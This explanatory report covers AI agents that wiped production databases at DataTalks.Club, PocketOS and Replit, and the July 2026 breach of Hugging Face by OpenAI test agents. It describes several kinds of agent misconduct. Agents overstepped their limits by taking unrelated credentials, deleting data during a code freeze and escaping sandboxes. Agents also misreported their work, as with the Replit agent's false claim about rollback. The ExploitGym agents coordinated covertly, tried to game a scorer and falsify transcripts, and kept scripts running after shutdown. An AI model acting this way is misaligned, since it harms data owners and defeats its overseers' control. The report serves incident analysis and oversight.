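# The database wipes and the Hugging Face attack cited at Wizard Watcher's audit-trail launch

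## What did Wizard Watcher launch, and what did its release claim?

In November 2026 the software vendor Wizard Watcher launched a product that keeps an audit trail of what AI agents do. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on computer systems as well as write text. An audit trail is an organisation's time-ordered record of who or what took each action, kept so that others can check it later. In its launch release, Wizard Watcher cited incidents in which AI agents had wiped databases and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

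Both kinds of incident have happened. In one well-known wipe, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live system and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai*. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an agent had breached its production infrastructure, as Underhill (2026) reported in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The attackers turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. Cotra (2026), one of the independent investigators, puts their number at about 700 in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

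The sales document puts quite different events side by side. PocketOS had given an agent access to its own systems, and the agent did its damage there, whereas Hugging Face had no part in running the agents that broke in. Whether a record of the agents' actions would have helped depends, in each case, on who would have kept it.

### How an agent acts on a computer system

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by putting it inside another program, usually called a harness, which carries out requests the model writes.

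Suppose a developer types an instruction to find out why customers cannot log in and fix the problem. The harness passes this to the model with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call, which is one request to run a command, query a database or use another program. It might first request the last hundred lines of the server's error log. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input. If those lines point to a fault in the table of user accounts, the model's next tool call may be a query to that table. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until something outside the loop stops it.

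No person has to be involved between the instruction and the final answer. Many harnesses can pause for a person's approval before risky tool calls, but a user who wants the work done overnight has a reason to turn the pauses off. Errors can also compound, because a mistaken guess in step four becomes part of the text the model uses to produce step five.

How much harm a bad tool call can do depends largely on the agent's access. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Agents often use the developer's credentials, either because the developer supplied them or because they were in a file the agent could open. A database typically checks whether a credential is valid and what it permits, but it can't tell from the credential alone whether a person or an agent sent the request. An administrator's credential would let the agent in the example delete the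 accounts table with a three-word command, while a read-only credential would only let it read the table.

The damage also depends on which copy of the data the command reaches. A production database holds the live data that a service and its customers depend on. Developers normally try out changes on a test copy, where a deleted table might take someone an afternoon to fix. The same deletion in production can take the service down, and when that happens to a business on the web, its customers lose access and it loses money, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The command can be identical in both places, and sometimes the only difference is the address or credential used with it.

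A backup is a copy of the data that someone can use to restore what is lost. It offers little protection when an agent can delete both the database and the backup with the same access.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from other systems. Developers use sandboxes to test agents whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Few useful sandboxes are completely sealed, because an agent may need to download a software package or reach a service to do its task. Each permitted connection is a possible way out. Isolation can also fail between sandboxes. In the Hugging Face incident, as Cotra describes it, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found an illicit way to communicate.

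An agent audit trail records the steps of the loop. For the login repair, it would hold the developer's instruction, each tool call and its result, and any approval a person gave, each with the time. Microsoft Azure's documentation, *Audit Agent Actions*, describes a working audit trail for an agent that investigates faults in computer services. The system logs nine types of event between the user's message and the agent's response, including tool calls, the text the model generated, and approvals. An operator can search the log to find out which tools the agent called, how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) an investigation used, and whether the agent waited for approval or went ahead alone.

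That last item is useful after a database is deleted. An ordinary database log may show that a valid credential sent a deletion command at 14:07, but it will not usually show that the command came from an agent on its eleventh tool call, that the original instruction was about a login page, or that an employee had clicked "approve" a minute before. A company needs these details to prevent a repeat, because a careless approval requires a different remedy from an agent that was allowed to act without approval.

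### The market for agent monitoring

Wizard Watcher had many competitors. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability* listed 13 tools that record what agents do step by step. Ten were open source or had an open-source edition, so users could inspect the code and run it themselves. The index checks each entry against the vendor's site, the code-hosting site GitHub or another public source, so its descriptions are more reliable about what the tools offer than about how well they work.

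Some products labeled "audit trail" only record what an agent does, while others can also block it, so buyers have to check more than the label. A recorder can run alongside the agent or read its logs afterwards. A blocker has to sit between the tool call and its execution, and the harness has to wait until the call is allowed or refused. The blocker also needs a rule for telling a disastrous deletion from a routine one. A rule that is too loose lets the disaster through, and one that is too strict repeatedly interrupts legitimate work. Recording is much easier to add to an existing system, since a faulty recorder need not interrupt anything.

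According to the Agent Security Index, Agent Beacon logs prompts, responses, commands, file edits and approvals across more than 20 coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and can forward the log to a company's security software. AgentOps traces and replays an agent's run to help find the fault. Agentmetry records tool events and flags risky sequences of them. Depending on how a company configures it, Agentmetry can also block a tool call at a hook, a point where the harness hands control to another program before executing the call.

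Recording also creates a risk, because a full log of an agent's work may contain customer data, internal commands and credentials. Arize Phoenix, another tool on the list, tightened its default settings in a version released on 30 October 2026. A fresh installation now accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless the operator changes this. Access from elsewhere requires authentication, and the operator must replace the default administrator password before first logging in.

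The open-source project Halo-record addresses a different weakness. The firm that runs an agent for a customer usually also keeps the log, and could edit it after an accident. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an audit trail that the vendor runs but cannot edit and that the customer can verify. It uses a hash chain, which links entries so that later changes can be detected. In *halo-record*, the developer, bkuan001, uses the more careful term "tamper-evident", which means that changes can be detected, though someone might still be able to alter or destroy the file.

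Codenotary's AgentMon Start is one of the commercial launches. Lagonsin (2026), in *Codenotary launches AgentMon Start for small businesses*, reported on 14 October that subscriptions start at 15 US dollars per user per month, with three development devices free for the first six months. A team of ten would pay 1,800 dollars a year at that rate. Codenotary designed the product for small and mid-sized firms that use agents to write software and have no dedicated security team. It tracks what agents do, what they access and what they spend on tokens, and it combines audit records with "policy controls". That phrase can cover anything from showing a warning on a dashboard to blocking an action, so a buyer worried about deletions would want to ask which it means.

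Airrived targeted larger companies in September with Agentic Observability, a feature of the platform on which its customers run their agents. It tracks an agent from the data it takes in to the actions that result. Lagonsin (2026), in *Airrived launches observability for enterprise AI agents*, adds that it should show who owns each agent, what permissions it has and what it costs. This is useful before any accident, since a company cannot withdraw an excessive permission it does not know about. But the feature is a form of monitoring, which does not by itself stop a tool call.

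Gurucul (2026) made a bolder promise later that month, when it advertised AI Risk and Response as a way to "detect and stop" risky AI behaviour before it escalates. To do that, a product has to recognise the danger in time, and the whole deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. In October, the startup Action State launched tools for another part of the problem, verifying interactions between AI agents (Gillin, 2026).

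All these sellers gain when customers worry about agents. Wizard Watcher had that interest when it chose which incidents to cite, and much of the field's research comes from companies that share it. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, and Cyera sells Agent Guardian. Asymptote Labs gives away Agent Beacon but has the same interest, because it also offers paid hosting and enterprise versions, and a user worried enough to install the free tool might buy them.

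Even analysts who advise buyers take a similar tone. *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, opens with an illustrative scene that names no company. A security chief is called at two in the morning because an agent has done something that nobody remembers approving, and nobody can find a record of why. IDC also claims that most enterprises cannot verify what their agents do, while more than a third already use agents in finance and accounting. If that is right, many companies cannot find out whether they have had a small incident of their own.

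The vendors' commercial interest is a reason to check their stories, and the incidents Wizard Watcher cited can be checked without relying on any vendor of monitoring software. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in August 2026. The evidence on PocketOS is thinner. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's account draws on a social media post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who knew of the loss first-hand but also ran the business that had given the agent access.

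## How have AI agents come to wipe databases?

Three people have given detailed accounts of an AI agent wiping one of their databases: Crane; Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course community DataTalks.Club; and Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. The company that hosted PocketOS's data has since published its own version of what happened in Crane's case. All three recovered data they had feared was lost, Grigorev and Crane from copies they had not known existed.

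### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is the most complete account, covering events almost hour by hour. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service AWS, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running the commands.

The work relied on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other cloud resources according to a written configuration. Terraform keeps a state file listing the real resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` shows what would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything on the list. Terraform ignores resources missing from the list, even if they run in the same account.

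Grigorev already managed the DataTalks.Club course platform this way. He added the new website to the same setup to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month, although Claude had recommended keeping the two apart. A mistake made while working on the new site could then affect the old platform.

He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. At about 10 p.m. the agent ran `plan` and then `apply`. Without the file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build a second copy of everything. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, asked the agent why it was creating so many, and cancelled the command. By then Terraform had created some duplicates.

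Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice that the agent then unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform.

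The agent then changed its method. "I cannot do it," it wrote. "I will do a terraform destroy." It said this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let the command run. At about 11 p.m. it deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers that spread visitors across servers, and the rest of the production system. His timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's usual confirmation.

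Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake left the state file missing, which explains the duplicates, but the deletion took a second mistake. The data was deleted because the state file came back. Inexperience does not explain the loss, since Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* introduces Grigorev as a teacher whose courses have reached more than 100,000 people and include Terraform.

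The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS had made a backup every night at 2 a.m. When Grigorev looked for the latest one, he found a log entry showing that AWS had created it, but no backup he could open. The agent's commands had enough access to delete the backups too, and AWS support confirmed that its systems had received a request to delete everything.

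Around midnight he paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) that he couldn't see, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He had already begun planning how to help current students without their records, but he had no such plan for the older courses, and that loss would have been permanent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

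PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes an accident on Friday 24 April 2026. The code editor Cursor's agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, the company's test copy. It found a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the block of storage that holds a database's files.

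It needed a working credential to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company, PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program, but the token also allowed its holder to delete production storage. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and that the company would never have stored it if anyone had known.

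The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request specified the volume by its identifier. Railway required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold production data. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups PocketOS kept at Railway were gone. The most recent other copy was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the missing three months from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. When Crane published the post more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether the rest of the data was recoverable.

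According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour from disaster backups. Railway keeps these copies at another site in case it loses a data centre, whether or not the customer has arranged backups.

Accounts differ on how complete the recovery was. The Deep Dive reported that a three-month gap remained, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was back "with all their data". Railway's version is more likely, though the company has an interest in claiming a full recovery, because the gap matches what Crane described on the Saturday, before Railway had restored anything. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS had recovered its data.

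Railway confirmed Crane's central claims that the agent found a token on the user's machine and sent the request, and that Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Railway and Crane described the backups differently. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that the backups were stored in the same volume they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion carried over to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. In either case, PocketOS could not reach them that Saturday.

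### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

The oldest of the three cases has the least certain cause. Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service where people build and host software by describing what they want to an agent (known as vibe coding). He had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts, according to the Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

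Lemkin then declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters in his instructions. A file of standing instructions also prohibited the agent from making further changes without explicit permission. When Lemkin returned to the project, the contact records were gone.

According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production at the time. The access Replit's agent needed to build the app therefore also let it change the live data, so it did not have to search for a credential. SaaStr concedes that it had never occurred to Lemkin's side that the development and live databases were the same.

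The step that did the damage is harder to identify. In messages that 80 Level reproduced, the agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. It then said it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission. Such a command usually changes a database's structure to match the one described in an app's code, so it can delete tables.

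But the agent also wrote that it ran the command because the database already looked empty, and that the tool had printed "No changes detected." If the database was already empty, something earlier had emptied it. The command could have done the damage if the database only looked empty, perhaps because a query had failed, but the tool should not have changed anything if it detected no changes to make. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a statement that the agent had deleted production data, but did not identify the command.

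Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent supplied these figures, and SaaStr later repeated them. The agent wrote that destroying the data had taken "seconds". It also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not restore the data.

That was wrong. According to the AI Incident Database, Lemkin posted on 19 July that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reversed changes to both the database and the code.

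Heise online reported that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives about the same figure for the total time he had spent building the app, so it is unclear how much of the work he had to repeat.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Lemkin and Crane both asked their agents to explain what had happened, and published the answers. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part". When Lemkin asked, it rated the severity 95 out of 100. Crane presented the PocketOS agent's answer as "the agent on the record, in writing". In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle" it was given.

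A person's confession is credible partly because the person may remember what they were thinking. An agent's explanation is generated like the rest of its text, as a reply that fits the conversation so far. The reply can be accurate about the commands, their results and the rules the agent was supposed to follow, because the conversation contains all of these. But unless the model wrote down its reason for choosing a particular command at the time, the conversation may not contain one. The model can still produce a reason, and a sweeping apology fits the conversation very well when an angry user has just described a disaster.

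Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent agreed. His question already included the deletion, the freeze and the lack of permission, so the agent's agreement added little information.

Some of what the agents wrote is inaccurate or inconsistent. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and it contradicted itself about the command that wiped the database. It also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had been building the app with it for nine days. The agent at PocketOS quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, but it made the deletion through a request to Railway, not through git. The spirit of the rule plainly covered the deletion, but the agent's claim to have violated every principle goes further than the quoted rule supports.

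The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised readers to treat the details with some skepticism, since some came from the chatbot. Railway confirmed the request and the token, so the evidence for the deletion at PocketOS does not depend on the agent's confession. The agent's reason for sending the request is much less certain, because the explanation comes from text it wrote afterwards. It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is plausible given where it was working.

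SaaStr wrote that Replit's agent had "lied" and tried to conceal what it had done. TechTarget reported that Masad explained the false statement about the rollback by saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". A model without the right documentation will often produce a confident answer anyway, which is enough to explain the error without any intention to deceive. Even so, SaaStr says the false answer nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had known what he had since learned.

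Text that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence of its reasons than an explanation it gives afterwards. Claude Code gave its reason for using `terraform destroy` before running the command, so that reason was part of the text from which it produced the next step. The reason may still not have caused the action, since a model can write a justification that has little influence on what it does. But Grigorev's later anger or disappointment could not have shaped it. When he asked afterwards where the database was, the agent answered only that it was gone. He could reconstruct the accident without a confession, from the commands and the state file.

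### The steps the incidents share

The commands and credentials show a similar sequence at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and a looser version of it at Replit.

In each case, a person or an agent misjudged what an action would affect. Grigorev and the agent both acted as if `terraform destroy` would remove only the duplicates. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging and deleted a production volume. Lemkin thought he was building in a preview that was separate from the live data. The people involved in the DataTalks.Club and Replit cases shared the mistake, so they had little reason to step in. Grigorev was watching when the agent proposed the destroy command, and it looked reasonable to him.

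The agent then had more access than its task required. This is clearest at PocketOS, which had created the token to manage domains. If Railway had limited the token to that purpose, the deletion request would have failed. Grigorev needed an agent to delete a few duplicates, but the access it used also covered the course platform. Replit's service itself gave the agent too much access, because building the app and changing the live data used the same database.

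The deletions also took effect at once. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing the data when a customer deleted a volume through its dashboard. An engineering post by Abdelwahab shows how the system schedules deletions for later by default. But the older API route that the agent used bypassed this delay. At DataTalks.Club, the auto-approve option removed the pause in which Grigorev might have read a list of what Terraform was about to delete.

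Finally, the action that deleted the database also deleted its backups. A hosting company may have good reason to delete both together, since a customer who closes a service probably does not want to keep paying for copies of it. The Replit case was an exception, since its rollback still worked and the data seemed unrecoverable only because the agent said it was.

Most of the weaknesses in these systems would have been just as dangerous if a person had been running the commands. A tired engineer could also load the wrong state file or paste the wrong identifier, and engineers made such mistakes long before agents existed. One reader of Grigorev's post unkindly asked whether he had also written a blog post after "accidentally" running a command that deletes everything on a production server.

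The agents contributed to the wipes through the way they dealt with obstacles. At DataTalks.Club, the agent could not finish deleting the duplicates one way, so it switched to a much more powerful command. At PocketOS, the agent came across a credential that did not work and looked for another. If the confession is right on this point, Replit's agent unexpectedly found an empty database and responded by running a command during a freeze. A person might do the same, but an employee allowed to work only in staging would probably hesitate before taking a token from an unrelated file and using it to delete storage. Abdelwahab similarly observes that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on.

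Written instructions did not prevent the wipes. PocketOS had safety rules in its project configuration, and Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze. But these rules were only text for the model to consider, and the systems that held the data did not block commands that broke them. SaaStr concluded that a true code freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit as it then worked.

### Who was to blame, and what changed

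Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault." He had let the agent run Terraform commands that he should have checked, and had relied on backups without testing whether he could restore them.

Based on that diagnosis, Grigorev no longer lets Claude Code run Terraform commands or write files in this work. It can generate a plan, which he reads before running anything himself. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and moved the state file to shared storage so that it no longer depends on one laptop. He also created backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated process restores a copy of the database and runs a simple query on it, which tests whether the backup works and leaves a recent replacement ready to start. He notes that anyone with enough access can switch off deletion protection before deleting anything.

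Crane blamed PocketOS's suppliers, calling the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying production systems. Crane also pointed to an incident in December 2025, when an agent kept running commands after a user told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the feature meant to restrict the agent.

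Crane put off discussing the model's share of the responsibility until a later article, but stressed that PocketOS had paid for Anthropic's flagship model, so nobody could say that a better one would have avoided the accident. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive published its article.

Railway at first came close to agreeing with Crane, with Cooper replying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab's later post was more defensive. He wrote that the request had a valid token and that Railway's API executed it as it would have executed one from a deployment script. He added that customers had built automated processes expecting the API to follow their instructions. But he also acknowledged that Railway had made it too easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

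Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about what tokens were available. Crane wrote that Railway did not let customers restrict a token at all, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full administrative power. That was too broad, since Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project that a customer can limit to one environment. But the restrictions he describes for these tokens concern where the holder can act. He mentions detailed control over what the holder can do only for a separate system that serves outside applications. Customers may still have been unable to get an ordinary token that could only manage domains.

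Others blamed the user. When sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's help forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply said that customers should be fine if they did not leave a production key in a random file "like this guy did". That is sound advice, but a customer has to know what the key can do to follow it, and Crane did not know. PocketOS is more clearly responsible for the backups, since its business depended on the data and its newest independent copy was three months old.

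Railway's fix suggests that the company could have prevented much of the damage. It extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Deployment scripts can still send the same request, but the customer has two days to reverse it. That would have been plenty of time for Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes. Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers create tokens.

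Replit accepted responsibility more plainly. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from production ones, gave the agent access to its internal documentation, and promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, since a user who leaves that mode is again relying on the agent to follow instructions.

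Under the current rules in Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that might remove data and waits for the user's approval, so users still have to read what they are approving. For instance, if someone renames a column and does not confirm the rename when asked, the data in that column is lost.

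Rolling an app back to an earlier checkpoint also no longer changes the production database, according to Replit's recovery guide. Users restore live data to an earlier point in time through a separate feature. If someone removes a production database, Replit keeps it for seven days before deleting it permanently.

Replit kept part of its earlier database system for almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss. Under that system, a user who copied an app also copied its database connection, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026.

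Railway now wants agents to connect through its MCP server, which gives them a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived credentials instead of a token stored on disk. The fixed set limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still choose the wrong tool, so Abdelwahab claimed too much in writing that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

He also described Railway's built-in agent as safe, since it holds destructive operations for the user to review. But a Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, had reported in a post on the company's forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, that the agent deleted a database and its disk and set up an empty one when asked to analyse a connection error. The disk had held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. The report is unverified, and the customer later marked it as solved without saying whether the data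 was recovered.

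## What happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face?

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. Agents taking the test escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for anything that might help them pass.

Three groups have reconstructed the attack from different evidence. Hugging Face used traces the attackers left outside OpenAI, and published its findings in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and in a longer technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI examined its own infrastructure and published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning, and published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning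 and collaboration*.

### The test

In an ExploitGym task, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

Some of the tasks have no solution, because a flaw can be real without giving an attacker a way to reach the flag. The people who build such tests can't always tell in advance which tasks these are. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI later found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

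Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents for the test, some with budgets that let them work for days. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, to see what the models could do without them. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

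The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI let the agents install software from its internally hosted copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. That copy could fetch packages from the internet, and thousands of agents shared it. It therefore linked the agents indirectly to the internet and to one another.

### Two months of warning signs

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not find a file it needed for its task and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Over the following days, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

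On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and to agents using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, took the system offline, blocked the route the agents had used and built a fresh copy. They told JFrog about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

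The rebuild happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the board was, although other employees had seen it weeks earlier. They had repaired the software without dealing with the agents' habit of misusing it. The research model had been trained with both the message board and internet access available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

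### From a message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages in Artifactory. The main board began at about 23:00 UTC, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could calculate the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those answers would have given them a perfect score. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts, the records of their work, to see whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that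 this did nothing for their scores.

Hundreds of agents joined projects to get around the imagined checker. Some tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier one, while others tried to falsify their transcripts or interfere with the scoring. One agent with a large budget acted as an organiser and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Several projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task. In one, agents left scripts running to send information about the scorer back to the board after the agents themselves had shut down.

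Hugging Face was useful to the agents because researchers publish benchmark data there, including records of how other models have attempted similar tests. On 9 July the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset of attempts at CyberGym, a closely related benchmark, and asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next morning another agent, called 38148c, found some on the public internet and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

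By then the agents also had a base outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running a CyberGym application that anyone could reach without logging in, and on 9 July agents took it over. Modal confirmed that nobody had compromised its own platform.

Early on 11 July, 38148c uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal private files, including production credentials. Other agents soon did the same. At about 16:00, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and the attack became the board's main activity. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several of the clusters, or groups of machines, that Hugging Face uses.

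At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process ended their runs, but do not know what it was. Enough agents remained to continue the attack. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents stole Hugging Face's source code, and the largest file the chronology lists, after the coordinators had stopped.

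### What they took and what they left alone

OpenAI found that agents ran code on 41 of the servers Hugging Face uses to process datasets and gained full control of at least one underlying machine. The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. They also copied some private data, partly encrypted, into public datasets on Hugging Face's site, so they may have exposed it to other people.

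This list is longer than the one Hugging Face gave on 16 July, when it reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face was then still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The file from the user's account means at least one user lost control of a private file.

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. Developers around the world download and run models from Hugging Face, so a tampered model could have spread the damage much further. The agents came closest on 13 July, when they modified a private source code repository and proposed a change to it. The proposal was closed without reaching Hugging Face's products.

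Unlike the wipes at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the attack does not seem to have destroyed any data. Part of the reason was restraint. One agent noticed that a key it held could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, wrote that doing so would pose "huge ethical risks", and left them running, but kept using its stolen credentials. The agents were also looking for information, which deleting things would not have helped them find.

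### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in. The company closed the route the attackers had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also got Modal to shut the agents out of the hijacked application. Some agents were still trying their keys on 13 July. One posted on the board that a credential had stopped working, while another attributed the error to an overloaded service and waited.

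When Hugging Face published its disclosure three days later, it did not know who was responsible. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without any. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines.

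On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this a favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it was responsible, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

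The Decoder, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, reported that OpenAI and Hugging Face did not communicate until around 20 July. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July is consistent with this if Wolf meant contact about the agents. Either way, OpenAI did not help stop the attack, except perhaps through whatever ended so many runs on 12 July.

### How Hugging Face pieced the attack together

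Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, too many for its staff to read quickly, so it used language models to analyze them. It tried commercial models first, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually take.

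Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

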